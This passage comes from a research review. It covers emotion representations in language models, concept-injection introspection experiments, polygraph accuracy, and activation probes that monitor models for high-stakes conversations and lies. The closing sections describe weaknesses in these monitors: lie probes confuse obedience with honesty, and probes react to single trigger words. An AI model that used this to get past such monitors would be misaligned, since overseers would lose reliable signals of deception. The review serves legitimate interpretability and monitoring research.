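| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.17 |

Both models had a clearer arousal axis when they read Gemma's stories, which rules out the possibility that each model represents its own writing best. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories may vary more in intensity, but they didn't test this. They used only nine stories per emotion, compared with 1,200 for Claude, so noise could have weakened the axis. On the other hand, the last four rows give the best result from any layer, so those results look better than they would for a layer chosen in advance.

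The arousal correlation can depend heavily on the choice of layer. In the smallest Gemma 2 model without instruction tuning, Hollowell found a correlation of 0.50 at layer 17 and 0.66 at layer 18. Hollowell's earlier paper, *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), reported 0.67 for the largest model, almost exactly Claude's figure. Hollowell still did not call the arousal axis replicated, because it appeared only in later layers and only with the full set of 171 emotions.

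In studies that build their emotion spaces differently, arousal isn't always the second component. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, analysed Llama 3.1-8B using neutral sentences and versions rewritten to express an emotion. Their first component resembled valence. The second looked more like dominance, the degree to which a person feels in control, and they suggest only tentatively that the fourth might be arousal. Dominance would be useful for telling fear from anger, since people usually feel less in control when afraid.

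Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, found both valence and arousal in Gemma and Llama models. They compared 26 emotions in English and Chinese using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features that are easier to interpret. The emotions formed overlapping clusters, and each dimension of a three-dimensional map correlated with both valence and arousal. But the map was constructed partly from the emotion labels, so the method itself produced some of the clustering.

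Even valence may not be a single axis that stays the same across a network's layers. When Gemma-4-E4B processed Apertus's stories, the first component stopped tracking valence around layer 18, though the overall arrangement of the emotions stayed similar. *Negative Before Positive* found that the open models it studied processed bad outcomes in early layers and good outcomes in middle to late ones.

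Researchers can readily find directions for individual emotions in language models, but whether they also find an arousal axis depends on the layer and the stories used. Physiologists have almost the reverse problem with the human body, where they can easily detect arousal but struggle to identify the emotion behind it.

### Concepts learned from text

The obvious objection to any parallel with the body is that these vectors represent emotion *concepts*. A language model learns from text in which people constantly name emotions, explain them and describe how they differ, so we would expect it to represent fear and anger differently. The signals that the heart and blood vessels send to the brain have no such labels, so the separation inside a model is no evidence about whether bodily signals can distinguish emotions.

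Sofroniew and colleagues largely agree. They don't find the arrangement of the emotions surprising and expect much simpler models of word meaning to show something similar. Hollowell tested this on Gemma 2 by averaging the fixed vectors that the model assigns to tokens before any layer has run. The resulting emotion vectors correlated at about 0.5 with human ratings of valence, but at only 0.12 to 0.18 with ratings of arousal. This suggests that valence comes largely from the choice of words, whereas arousal depends more on how later layers process those words.

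Hollowell also split the topics in half and tried to match each emotion's vector from one half with the same emotion's vector from the other. Simple word counts from the stories picked the right match out of 171 about 88% of the time, and removing the emotion names made no difference. Stories about fear evidently share a vocabulary even when they have different plots and never mention fear.

The way researchers make the vectors adds to the problem. They average the stories under each label, which produces a vector whether or not the stories share an underlying state. Like the average bodily pattern for anger, this vector may match no single episode. The stories are also unusually clear examples, because the researchers prompted Claude to convey each emotion through actions, thoughts, dialogue and "physical sensations and body language" so that a reader would recognise it. A story about fear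 can therefore include a pounding heart and trembling hands because writers use them to signal fear. If the model separates fear from anger partly by such details, it has learned how people describe bodies in the two emotions, and those descriptions could be much more clear-cut than the actual bodily responses.

Tests on human-written text support this suspicion. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, trained probes to pick one of six emotions from Llama 3.1-8B's activations. In the final layer, the probes were right 95% of the time on text written by a language model but only 54% of the time on Twitter posts. Accuracy on the Twitter posts rose to 79% when the model was prompted to identify the emotion, so the model could extract more information about the emotion than the probes could ordinarily read from that layer. Reichman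 and colleagues' probes averaged between 42% and 46% across eight collections of human-written text, depending on the model. On one collection of tweets, the probes for four of the five models scored just 11%.

But the probes pick up more than the style of a particular dataset. Maheswaran and Desarkar took emotion directions from one set of texts and used them on another to decide which of two passages expressed a given emotion, with little loss of accuracy. The Tylenol example is also hard to explain by vocabulary, because only a number changed. And the steering results show that, at least in Claude, the vectors influence the model's output as well as represent what a text is about.

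That shows that the vectors are more than labels, but it doesn't make them similar to a bodily response. A person's concept of fear can also affect what they do, as when they decide a situation is frightening and leave. The closest human counterpart to an emotion vector is probably what people know and say about their emotions. In Kragel and LaBar's experiment, self-reports identified the emotion better than bodily recordings did (88% against 58%), so a high score for a model's emotion probes should be compared with the 88%.

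Sofroniew and colleagues note that human emotions involve a heartbeat, hormones and facial expressions, which language models don't have. They call the patterns they found *functional emotions* and say that these do not imply that the model feels anything.

A fairer comparison would use only the model's activations, so it wouldn't depend on whether a model has anything like a body. Researchers could collect human-written passages about fear and anger, match them for intensity, and see how often the arousal axis alone identifies the emotion. They could then repeat the test with the whole activation vector, using passages from new authors and situations. Both readings would come from the same text and the same activations, so any difference would measure what the arousal axis leaves out.

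## Altering a model's activations and asking what it notices

Sofroniew and colleagues added emotion vectors to Claude's activations and measured what the model did next. Other researchers add a vector and then ask the model whether it notices anything unusual and, if so, what the added concept is. These researchers know which concept they added, so they can check the model's answer, whereas Marañón could not check what his patients said they felt.

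### Injected "thoughts" in Claude

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, introduced this test on Claude models at Anthropic. It works as follows:

1. The researcher gives the model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word, such as "dust", and records the residual stream just before the reply. Subtracting the average for many other words leaves a vector for the concept.
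2. A new prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's activations and will do so in half of the trials.
3. The prompt then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and what it is about. From just before this question until the end of the reply, the researcher adds the concept vector to the residual stream.
4. A second model grades the reply. A success has to be coherent, report an injected thought, name the right concept, and report the thought before mentioning the concept.

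The last condition is needed because steering makes a model talk about the concept, so the model could read its own words and infer that somebody had interfered with it. In one failed trial, the model denied noticing anything, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then reported an injection.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the layer and strength that worked best. Weak injections usually went unnoticed, while very strong ones dominated the reply or turned it into gibberish. In 100 trials without an injection, the models released to the public gave no false alarms.

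This score counts only trials in which the model both detected the injection and identified the concept, but some of Lindsey's smaller experiments suggest that a model can do the first without the second. Random vectors injected at a high strength triggered a report in nine of 100 trials, and reversed concept vectors triggered reports about as well as the originals. In both cases, the words the model gave, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no visible pattern. When the prompt didn't explain injections and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, an injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of the 50 replies hinted at the right concept.

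### Detecting an injection and guessing "apple"

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) measured detection and identification separately, using 821 concepts and two of the largest models with downloadable weights, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. The table shows the lowest and highest rates among the layers where they injected the concept, averaged over injection strengths.

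| Model | Detection: lowest | Detection: highest | Correct naming: lowest | Correct naming: highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 3.6% (layer 80) | 53.9% (layer 30) | 1.3% (layer 80) | 13.9% (layer 70) |
| Llama | 4.3% (layer 70) | 31.7% (layer 30) | 0.7% (layer 80) | 12.9% (layer 30) |

Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so the true rate of false reports could still be several per cent. The percentages also exclude incoherent replies, which were common at high injection strengths.

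In Qwen, detection was most common at layer 30 and correct naming at layer 70. Correct naming was rare at every layer, but still far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 821 concepts. So the replies carry some information about the concept, and the dispute is over how that information reaches them.

Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times. Of those guesses, 74.8% were "apple" and 6.0% were "dog", the second most common. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete and more pleasant than the concepts Lederman and Mahowald had injected. If the model had a blurred impression of the concept, it should have made related mistakes, such as "cake" for "bread".

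The arousal experiments left open whether wrong labels come from the situation or from a bias in the signal itself, which would make the same few errors recur. Maslach's participants tended to interpret unexplained arousal as something bad. Qwen and Llama tend to name a fruit, such as "apple", when they misidentify a disturbance. Qwen's recurring errors may reflect its word preferences more than the signal, because it gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked simply to name a word. This explanation doesn't work for Llama, which gives "apple" only 0.01% on the same prompt.

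### Where the right names come from

Lederman and Mahowald propose that detection is *content-agnostic*, meaning that the model detects that something is unusual but not what it is. On this account, it may then name the thing by falling back on a default noun, using a clue in the text, or saying the right word because steering has made that word more likely. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people make up explanations for their own behaviour. They tested the idea in three ways.

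The researchers replaced the model's usual acknowledgement in the prompt, "Ok," with the name of the concept they were about to inject, such as "Bread." At layer 35, this raised the rate at which Qwen correctly named the concept from 6.1% to 23.8%. Detection also improved, but by at most 11.4 percentage points at any layer. When nothing was injected, Qwen never falsely reported an injection, even with the word in the prompt. The model could apparently use the word as a label once it had detected something.

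When the researchers removed the steering vector at the end of the question, Qwen detected the injection about as often as before, but it mentioned the concept much less often for injections at layer 50 and later. This suggests that steering during the reply caused Qwen to name the concept. The evidence for this is weakest at the most important layers. For injections at layers 20 to 40, which include the layers where Lederman and Mahowald had the best evidence that detection was genuine, stopping early made no significant difference to how often Qwen mentioned the concept.

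Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's replies. Correct names appeared later, about 15 words in for injections at layer 20 and about 43 words in for injections at layer 35. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model gives its default answer unless steering has time to override it. The delay is also consistent with the model having a faint trace of the concept and needing several steps to put it into words.

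Together, the three tests are good evidence that noticing and naming are at least partly separate processes. They are weaker evidence that correct names come only from steering, because none of them measures how often steering alone would produce the right word in answer to the same question.

### Many specific features and a few shared gates

A detector can respond to something different for each concept and still produce the same alarm for all of them. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found such a circuit in Gemma 3-27B, as they report in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. They used transcoders, which are trained separately to approximate a network's layers and split each layer's work into many features that are easier to interpret.

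The researchers injected concepts at layer 37 of 62 and traced the effect forward. The injection activates features in the layers just after it that they call *evidence carriers*. There are hundreds of thousands of these, and each becomes more active as the injection pushes further in the direction that feature responds to. Some are quite specific, such as one for geological terms that becomes active when the concept is "granite". Others respond to interjections and informal changes of subject.

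From layer 45 onwards, another group, the *gate features*, promotes the answer "No". These features are active by default, but when enough evidence has accumulated, the evidence carriers suppress them and the model can answer "Yes".

An invented example with two carriers shows what this loses. Let $\delta$ be the change that the injection makes to the residual stream, and let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be directions for bread and granite, at right angles to each other. The activity of the gate is

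$$g = \max\big(0,\; 5 - \max(0, \delta \cdot v_1) - \max(0, \delta \cdot v_2)\big).$$

Suppose the model answers "Yes" when the gate, $g$, falls below 3. Injecting 1 unit of bread leaves the gate at 4, so the model doesn't report a thought. Injecting 3 units of either bread or granite lowers it to 2, and the model reports one. Nobody could tell bread from granite by looking at the gate, although the carriers one step earlier differ completely. Cannon attributed uniformity to fibres that branch out, but here it arises because many specific features converge on a few shared ones.

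The researchers tested the gates by resetting them to the activity they have without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%, a loss of about three quarters. To test naming separately, they started the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought and let it fill in the concept. Resetting the gates lowered correct naming from 57.7% to 46.2%, a loss of about a fifth. Injections into the middle layers were also the easiest to detect, while those into late layers were the easiest to name, which suggests that naming relies largely on other, later parts of the network.

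The evidence for the carriers is less direct. Disabling all of them roughly doubled the main gate's activity, as the account predicts, but disabling only the top-ranked ones reduced detection modestly. Many features each contribute a little, so it is hard to show that any particular one matters.

The alarm is also more sensitive to some concepts than others. The model detected "trees" in 97% of trials and "monuments" in none. If these were the only two possibilities and equally likely, someone told only whether the model had detected a concept could identify it with 98.5% accuracy. A mechanism that does not respond to a concept's meaning can therefore still provide information about which concept it was.

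*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found a similar division between whether a model reports an injection and where it locates it. The researchers injected a concept at one of ten marked tokens, or nowhere, and asked three smaller models to give the position or answer "none". Attention heads carry information from one token to another. A group of 32 heads influenced whether the model reported any position, and one or two heads in a later layer influenced which position it chose. When the researchers copied in the 32 heads' output from an injection at one position and the later heads' output from an injection at a second position, the models named the second position in about 38 to 40% of trials and the first in 3 to 5%.

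### A shared direction after training

Researchers can also train models to detect injections. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 new ones. Training raised the detection rate of the best detector, Qwen 2.5 32B, from 7.9% to 95.5%. The trained model named the concept in 71.2% of trials and gave no false alarms. Low detection rates in ordinary models therefore don't mean that their activations lack information about the injection.

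Rivera and Africa tracked how the change caused by an injection develops across the layers of Gemma 2 9B. Their detection direction is the average change at the last layer over many concepts. At the layer of the injection, the changes for different concepts pointed in different directions, with a cosine of about 0.2 to the detection direction. The network gradually turned them towards a common direction, and the cosine reached about 0.75 by the last layer.

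Squaring the cosine gives the share of a vector's squared length that lies along a direction. By this measure, the shared part grew from about 4% to 56%. The remaining 44% could still differ enough between concepts to identify them, and this model did name 78.2% of the new concepts correctly. The shared direction can serve as a nonspecific alarm while the rest of the vector carries information about which concept triggered it.

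To test whether it matters that the intermediate layers turn the injected vector, the researchers skipped those layers and added a vector directly at the end. When they added a prediction of the turned vector, the model's probability of reporting an injection was 0.503, compared with 0.502 after a normal injection. Adding the original concept vector at that point gave only 0.326, hardly more than random noise did. This is good causal evidence that the turning matters in the trained model. An untrained Gemma transforms injected vectors in a similar way, but towards a direction that doesn't trigger a report, so training seems to have redirected an existing process.

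### Size or direction

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a very simple rule could pass a detection test. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activation norm exceeded some threshold might be right every time without monitoring its own state in any interesting sense. If a model detects changes this way, its report reflects only the norm, which is the crudest global signal available.

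Current models don't seem to work this way. Researchers have repeatedly replaced the concept vector with a random vector of equal norm, which disturbs the activations by the same amount but has no particular meaning:

- Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that concept vectors raised the probability of "yes" by 21.1 percentage points on average in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Random vectors raised it by 0.24.
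- Zou and colleagues found that models located random vectors less often than chance would predict.
- Rivera and Africa's Gemma model correctly rejected 94% of random vectors, though its training had included such vectors, so it may simply have learned to ignore them.

The geometry makes this less surprising. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost at right angles to the residual stream. Adding one that is 20% as long as the stream lengthens the stream by only 2% but turns it by about 11 degrees, so a detector that measures only the norm would register little change.

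Zou and colleagues also asked why models locate some concepts better than others. In the heads that control whether the model reports a change, the well-located concepts produced changes 1.04 to 1.22 times as large as the others did. The difference was greater in how well the changes lined up with what the heads were reading, where the well-located concepts scored 1.13 to 3.85 times as high. So the alarm depends on direction as well as strength. It may respond to any meaningful concept that is out of place but not to noise. That would make it selective, but it still wouldn't show which concept is present.

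### A general shift towards "yes"

A model might also answer "yes" because the injection makes "yes" more likely in general. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. The model appeared to detect strong injections at the first layer with 97.3% accuracy, after an adjustment for its usual preference for "no". The researchers then made the same injections while asking questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The table shows how far injections moved the logit for "yes" relative to the logit for "no".

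| Injection layer | Question about an injected thought | Unrelated question with the answer "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.65 | +1.66 |
| 4 | +0.49 | +0.50 |
| 8 | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| 30 | −0.41 | −0.39 |

The shifts were almost identical, so the apparent detection was entirely a general effect on yes/no answers. This effect favoured "yes" only at the earliest layers and "no" at later ones. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) also treats yes/no detection in small models as unreliable for this reason.

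The objection is much weaker for larger models. Claude showed no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions, and Lederman and Mahowald found little sign of a general bias in their two models, though they did find a narrower one. With a strong injection at layer 30, Qwen also claimed in 29% of its coherent replies that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many other layers, it said that *another* model had received an injection as often as it said that it had received one itself. The 53.9% detection rate at layer 30 still exceeded the rates for all these controls, but part of it probably reflects a tendency to agree with strange claims about minds.

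Asking the model to choose between sentences avoids this bias, because a shift towards "yes" doesn't help it pick the right one. Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked Llama which injection was stronger. It was right up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked which one. Accuracy reached 88%, compared with 10% for guessing. However, these are the best results from many settings, and both abilities disappeared when the injection came after roughly the first third of the layers.

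If the errors were spread evenly, 88% accuracy would provide about 2.4 of the 3.3 bits needed to identify the location perfectly. That is a lot of information from a model that had seemed to have no access to its own state, but it concerns the size and location of the disturbance, not its content. A detector that measured only the size of the disturbance at each sentence could pass both tests, so the results are compatible with Lederman and Mahowald's content-agnostic account.

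### Information about which concept

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have the best evidence against that account. They steered their Qwen model only while it processed an earlier part of the conversation, and removed the vector before asking anything. The text was the same with and without an injection, so any difference in the answer had to come from traces that the injection left in the model's stored activations.

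When the prompt contained only a question about an injected thought, the model's probability of answering "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Adding an explanation of how a transformer could access its earlier states raised these figures to 0.8% and 39.9%. Even without the explanation, the middle layers showed signs of detection, but the last few layers weakened them.

They then gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts in random order and asked for the number of the injected one. Perfect identification would provide 3.17 bits of information, and an alarm that responded the same way to every concept would provide none. They read the answer from a layer near the end of the model. The best of 24 prompts yielded 1.66 bits, about half the maximum, and the worst yielded 0.52.

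With the best prompt, the model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time, "death" 89% and "truth" 86%, but never "cats" or "bread". Some of this success may be a milder version of the apple effect. With another prompt, where the total was 1.05 bits, the model chose "programming" in 43% of its answers across all concepts. That is a natural default for a model trained on computer code, and it raises its score when the injected concept is programming. "Love" is better evidence of identification, because the model chose it eight times as often after an injection of love as it did on average.

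Lederman and Mahowald reply that steering can raise the probability of a concept without the model recognising that anyone has injected it. The effects of steering may simply persist. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this as a limit on what they have shown. They argue that the shuffled list rules out the simplest version of this explanation, in which the model just outputs a concept word, since the right answer was a digit that changed from trial to trial. But the concept could still be active enough to make one item on the list stand out, as a recent conversation about cats might draw a person's eye to "cats".

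One of the paper's own results supports this reading. Under the prompt that yielded the most information about which concept was present, this smaller Qwen could not tell whether there had been an injection. Across the 24 prompts, better detection tended to go with better identification (r = 0.68), but the correlation was weak and not significant in two larger models. Qwen3-235B often shows the opposite pattern, detecting an injection without being able to name the concept.

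Researchers can test how much naming comes from steering alone by making the same injection and changing only the question. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Did I See It or Think It?* with models that process images as well as text. When they showed Gemma 3-27B a blank grey image and asked about injected thoughts, it detected the injection and named the exact concept in 31.3% of trials. It gave the concept in 3.3% of trials when asked for the first word that came to mind. If steering were the whole explanation, the two figures should have been much closer.

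This is a problem for the claim that correct names come only from steering, at least in Gemma. It isn't conclusive, because a request for the first word that comes to mind may have a strong default answer that the injection would have to overcome. Gemma was also the exception. As Lederman and Mahowald would predict, Qwen3-VL-8B detected 61% of injections but named only 3.3% of the concepts, fewer than the 8.7% it produced when asked for the first word.

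### What an outsider could have guessed

Siyuan Song and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, propose a stricter standard for introspection, under which a model must report its state more reliably than an outsider could with the same or less computation. They applied this standard to models judging their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Anyone who reads a wild, disjointed text can guess that the temperature was high, so a model can appear to know its temperature without introspecting in this sense. The models they tested did not meet the standard.

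Concept injection does better here, because an outsider who sees only the prompt can't know what the researcher added. But a correct report may still reflect only a general sense that something is odd. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these trials as injections. Even when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models could not reliably tell manipulated prompts from injections. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues object that a manipulated prompt also changes a model's activations, so the models may be detecting a real change and mistaking its source.

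Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found the same confusion with pictures. Gemma reported seeing the injected concept in a blank image more often as the injection grew stronger, from none of the trials at the lowest strength to 51% at a higher one. Showing it a picture of an unrelated object cut detection from 44.7% to 15.3%. With a slightly reworded prompt and no injection, Gemma reported injected thoughts for 93% of ordinary pictures. It reported a thought about temptation when shown an apple, and one about loyalty when shown a dog. These labels came from the pictures, and anyone looking at them could have suggested the same ones.

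## Use in the field: lie detectors and activation monitors

Gemma's reports of injected thoughts in response to ordinary pictures had no practical consequences, but people outside the laboratory act on such readings. A polygraph examiner may conclude from a strong bodily response that somebody is lying, and an AI developer may conclude from a high probe score that a model is deceiving its user. Experiments usually show how often lying produces a response, but the examiner and the developer need to know what share of the responses they see come from lying.

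### What a polygraph examination compares

A polygraph records breathing, sweating, heart rate and blood pressure while a person answers questions. People differ in their resting levels and in how strongly they react, so examiners compare each person's responses to different questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of the evidence by a body that advises the US government, describes three ways of choosing the questions.

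- **Relevant–irrelevant test.** The examiner mixes questions about the crime with neutral ones such as "Is today Friday?" A stronger response to the questions about the crime counts as a sign of lying.
- **Comparison question test.** The examiner also asks uncomfortable questions about the person's past, such as whether they ever stole from somebody who trusted them. Innocent people should worry more about these than about a crime they didn't commit, while guilty people should react more to the crime.
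- **Concealed information test.** The examiner asks about details that only somebody with knowledge of the crime would recognise, such as whether the victim's dress was red, yellow or blue. A person who keeps reacting most to the correct details probably knows them.

Before a polygraph test, the examiner often tries to convince the person that the machine will detect any lie. *Lie Detection and the Polygraph*, the opening chapter of the same National Academies review, describes demonstrations in which the person lies about something unimportant and the examiner shows that the machine detected it. Examiners sometimes use deception in these demonstrations. The test result therefore depends on the interview as well as on the person's bodily responses.

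### Fear of being disbelieved

An innocent person can have good reason to fear the question about the crime. The National Research Council gives the example of a weapons scientist, who might react more to "Have you committed espionage?" than to a question about taking something that belonged to someone else. People who have faced false accusations before, people who think the examiner suspects them, and innocent witnesses who have to recall a violent crime could react in the same way. Fear raises the same measurements in all these people, and the recording doesn't show what they are afraid of.

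The response may not require a lie. In an experiment called the card test, a person picks one card from a set. That card produces a different response from the others when the person denies picking it, and also when the person claims to have picked every card, even though the claim is then true only for that card. The response seems to depend on what the card means to the person.

Early lie-detection researchers thought of the state behind a lie as fear or arousal, and Cannon's idea of a diffuse sympathetic discharge helped to justify measuring that state in several organs at once. The National Research Council concluded that Cannon's idea had failed empirical tests, because autonomic measures often correlate weakly and sometimes move in opposite directions. Mendes, however, describes the usual sympathetic measures as highly correlated, so the strength of the correlation may depend on the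 task and on which measures researchers compare.

If a polygraph's measures all rise together, they can't separate fear of being caught from fear of being disbelieved. If they don't, adding them into a total score may discard a pattern that could separate the two. Computer scoring could weight each measure better, as in the ten-channel example, but the National Research Council found no demonstration that this had improved accuracy.

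### How accurate the polygraph is

The National Research Council estimated the accuracy of lie detectors from 57 studies, which provided 52 sets of laboratory results, covering 3,099 examinations, and seven sets from real investigations, covering 582. Its accuracy index is the same measure as AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. The median was 0.86 in the laboratory and 0.89 in the field, and the middle half of all the results lay between 0.81 and 0.91.

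The polygraph detects something related to lying, at least in people who haven't tried to influence the result. But in studies where the test wrongly flagged about 10% of truthful people, it detected between 43% and 100% of liars, and the Council could explain little of this variation. Most of the relevant studies also fell short of the quality that US research agencies usually require for funding.

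The Council thought even the average overstated the test's accuracy in real investigations. Laboratory studies mostly used mock crimes, with little at stake for anyone who failed. Studies of real investigations used cases in which the truth later became fairly clear, sometimes because the person confessed. A failed polygraph test can lead to a confession, and the studies would then count the test as correct. Examiners also often knew the other evidence, which could have influenced how they ran the test.

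The concealed information test has a better rationale, because an innocent person has no reason to react more to the right answer than to the wrong ones. On a test of five questions with five options each, an innocent person would react most to the right answer every time in about 0.03% of cases. The test's median accuracy was 0.88, compared with 0.85 for comparison questions, but the difference was not statistically significant. Examiners also can't use the test to screen employees, because they have no particular crime to ask about.

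Later researchers have disagreed about how to read this evidence. Honts, Thurber and Handler, in *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Comparison Question Polygraph Test*, pooled 138 sets of results and found that the test provides more information than people's unaided attempts to detect lies. The paper lists Converus, which sells lie-detection tests, among its authors' affiliations. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019) disputes claims that the test is at least 90% accurate. It finds that the quality of research has changed little since 2003 and that the Council's main conclusions still stand. Both papers agree that the test does better than chance. Glomb (2026), in *Toward a New Paradigm in Deception Detection*, proposed treating the bodily responses as signs of how a person appraises a question instead of as direct signs of lying, which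 would fit the card test.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Most polygraph research concerns a known incident, and often about half the people tested are guilty. Spies are much rarer among employees. The National Research Council imagined screening 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, with a test whose accuracy index is 0.90. It considered this better than the polygraph is likely to achieve. The table shows the results for two cut-offs.

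| | Cut-off that catches most spies | Cut-off that spares most loyal employees |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Share of failures who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

With the lower cut-off, 80% of spies fail the test and only 16% of loyal employees do, so a spy is five times as likely to fail. The odds that a person who fails is a spy are

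$$\frac{P(\text{spy}\mid\text{fail})}{P(\text{loyal}\mid\text{fail})} = \frac{P(\text{fail}\mid\text{spy})}{P(\text{fail}\mid\text{loyal})} \times \frac{P(\text{spy})}{P(\text{loyal})} \approx 5 \times \frac{1}{999} \approx \frac{1}{200}.$$

If half the employees were spies, 83% of the people who failed the same test at the same cut-off would be spies. The higher cut-off classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but declaring everybody loyal would classify 99.9% correctly.

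Doctors sometimes use imperfect tests to screen for rare diseases, because they can follow a positive result with a more accurate test. The Council noted that no such follow-up exists for the polygraph, so investigators would have to look into hundreds of loyal employees to find one spy. In October 2006, the US Department of Energy stopped using polygraphs to screen employees unless it had a specific cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009).

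### A probe for high-stakes conversations

The same arithmetic applies to probes that monitor language models. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe trained to recognise conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. The probe takes the residual stream of Llama 3.3 70B at layer 31 of 80 as input and gives some tokens more weight than others.

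Another model, GPT-4o, generated the training conversations and labelled them as high or low stakes. In early attempts, particular words revealed the label, so the researchers asked for more varied situations and styles and removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could label too easily. They then tested the probe on six other collections, including medical records, discussions of mental health, and requests that people had written to provoke harmful answers. The probe's average AUROC was above 0.91.

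That is good evidence that the probe learned more than the style of its training data. But GPT-4o also labelled the test conversations, so the probe may have learned GPT-4o's idea of high stakes. Human labels agreed well with GPT-4o's, which reduces this concern, but they agreed less for collections where the stakes were ambiguous.

With a cut-off that wrongly flags 1% of low-stakes conversations, the probe caught 43% of high-stakes ones. Even the best language model the researchers used as a monitor caught only 55% at the same rate of false alarms. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so about 98% of the probe's alarms would have been correct. That share would fall to about 30% if one conversation in 100 were high-stakes, and to about 4% at one in 1,000, the rate of spies in the Council's example. High-stakes conversations are probably much more common than that for a public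 chatbot.

The probe responds partly to vocabulary that usually accompanies danger. In one false alarm, it gave a high score to a question from someone who had used the emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery and wondered whether this was wrong. When the researchers removed the word "emergency", the score fell below the cut-off. A handful of hand-written examples can't show how often this happens, but the broad test results suggest that single words don't explain most of the probe's success.

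McKenzie and colleagues suggest using the probe as a first filter and passing uncertain cases to a larger model. This works better than using either alone for most of the larger models they tried, and it takes a fraction of the compute needed to run a large model on everything. It also allows a follow-up test, which the polygraph lacks because an employee's pulse contains no further evidence about espionage. A second model or a person can read the flagged conversation and check whether anyone is in danger.

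### Lies, role-play and obedience

Deception is harder to check by reading the text, because a lie may look exactly like an honest mistake. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested probes from earlier work on 8,916 answers from three models. Half the answers were true. The models gave the other half while playing one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician.

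In the first test, the true answers followed an instruction to be a helpful assistant, and the false ones followed an instruction to play the character. Most of the probes did well, but they could have done so by recognising only the instruction. The researchers therefore tested the probes again with both true and false answers following the same instruction to play the character.

They also built a test in which the true answer disobeyed the user's instruction. The user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe compares "(13)", which is correct but in round brackets, with "[11]", which follows the format but is wrong. The table gives AUROC scores for Llama 3.3 70B. A score below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank the false answer as more truthful.

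| What the probe learned from | Different instructions | Same character instruction | True answer disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| True statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Characters with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| The model's answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
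| Replies that repeat or contradict facts in the instructions | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| New probe: true and false statements, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The probe in the second row was trained to distinguish two instructions, using data with no false statements. Its score fell below chance when the instruction was the same for both answers. In the last column, all five earlier probes favored the wrong answer in the correct brackets. This is strong evidence that they partly measure whether the model is following instructions, which usually coincides with honesty in their training data.

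The new probe avoids this mistake because its training data included true answers that disobeyed orders. Its perfect score is less impressive than it looks, since von Klinski and colleagues designed the training data to remove the problem that the test measures. Its 0.98 on the characters is better evidence because it had not trained on them. The researchers expect other confusions they haven't found. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the obedience test and two similar ones almost perfectly but scored only 0.17 when the answers shared a character's instruction.

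These scores don't give a false positive rate, because that depends on the cut-off. But a probe that scores 0.33 on the characters will rate many true statements as more suspicious than false ones. For example, a model playing a flat-earther would appear to be lying when it admitted that the Earth is round, perhaps because it had stepped out of character.

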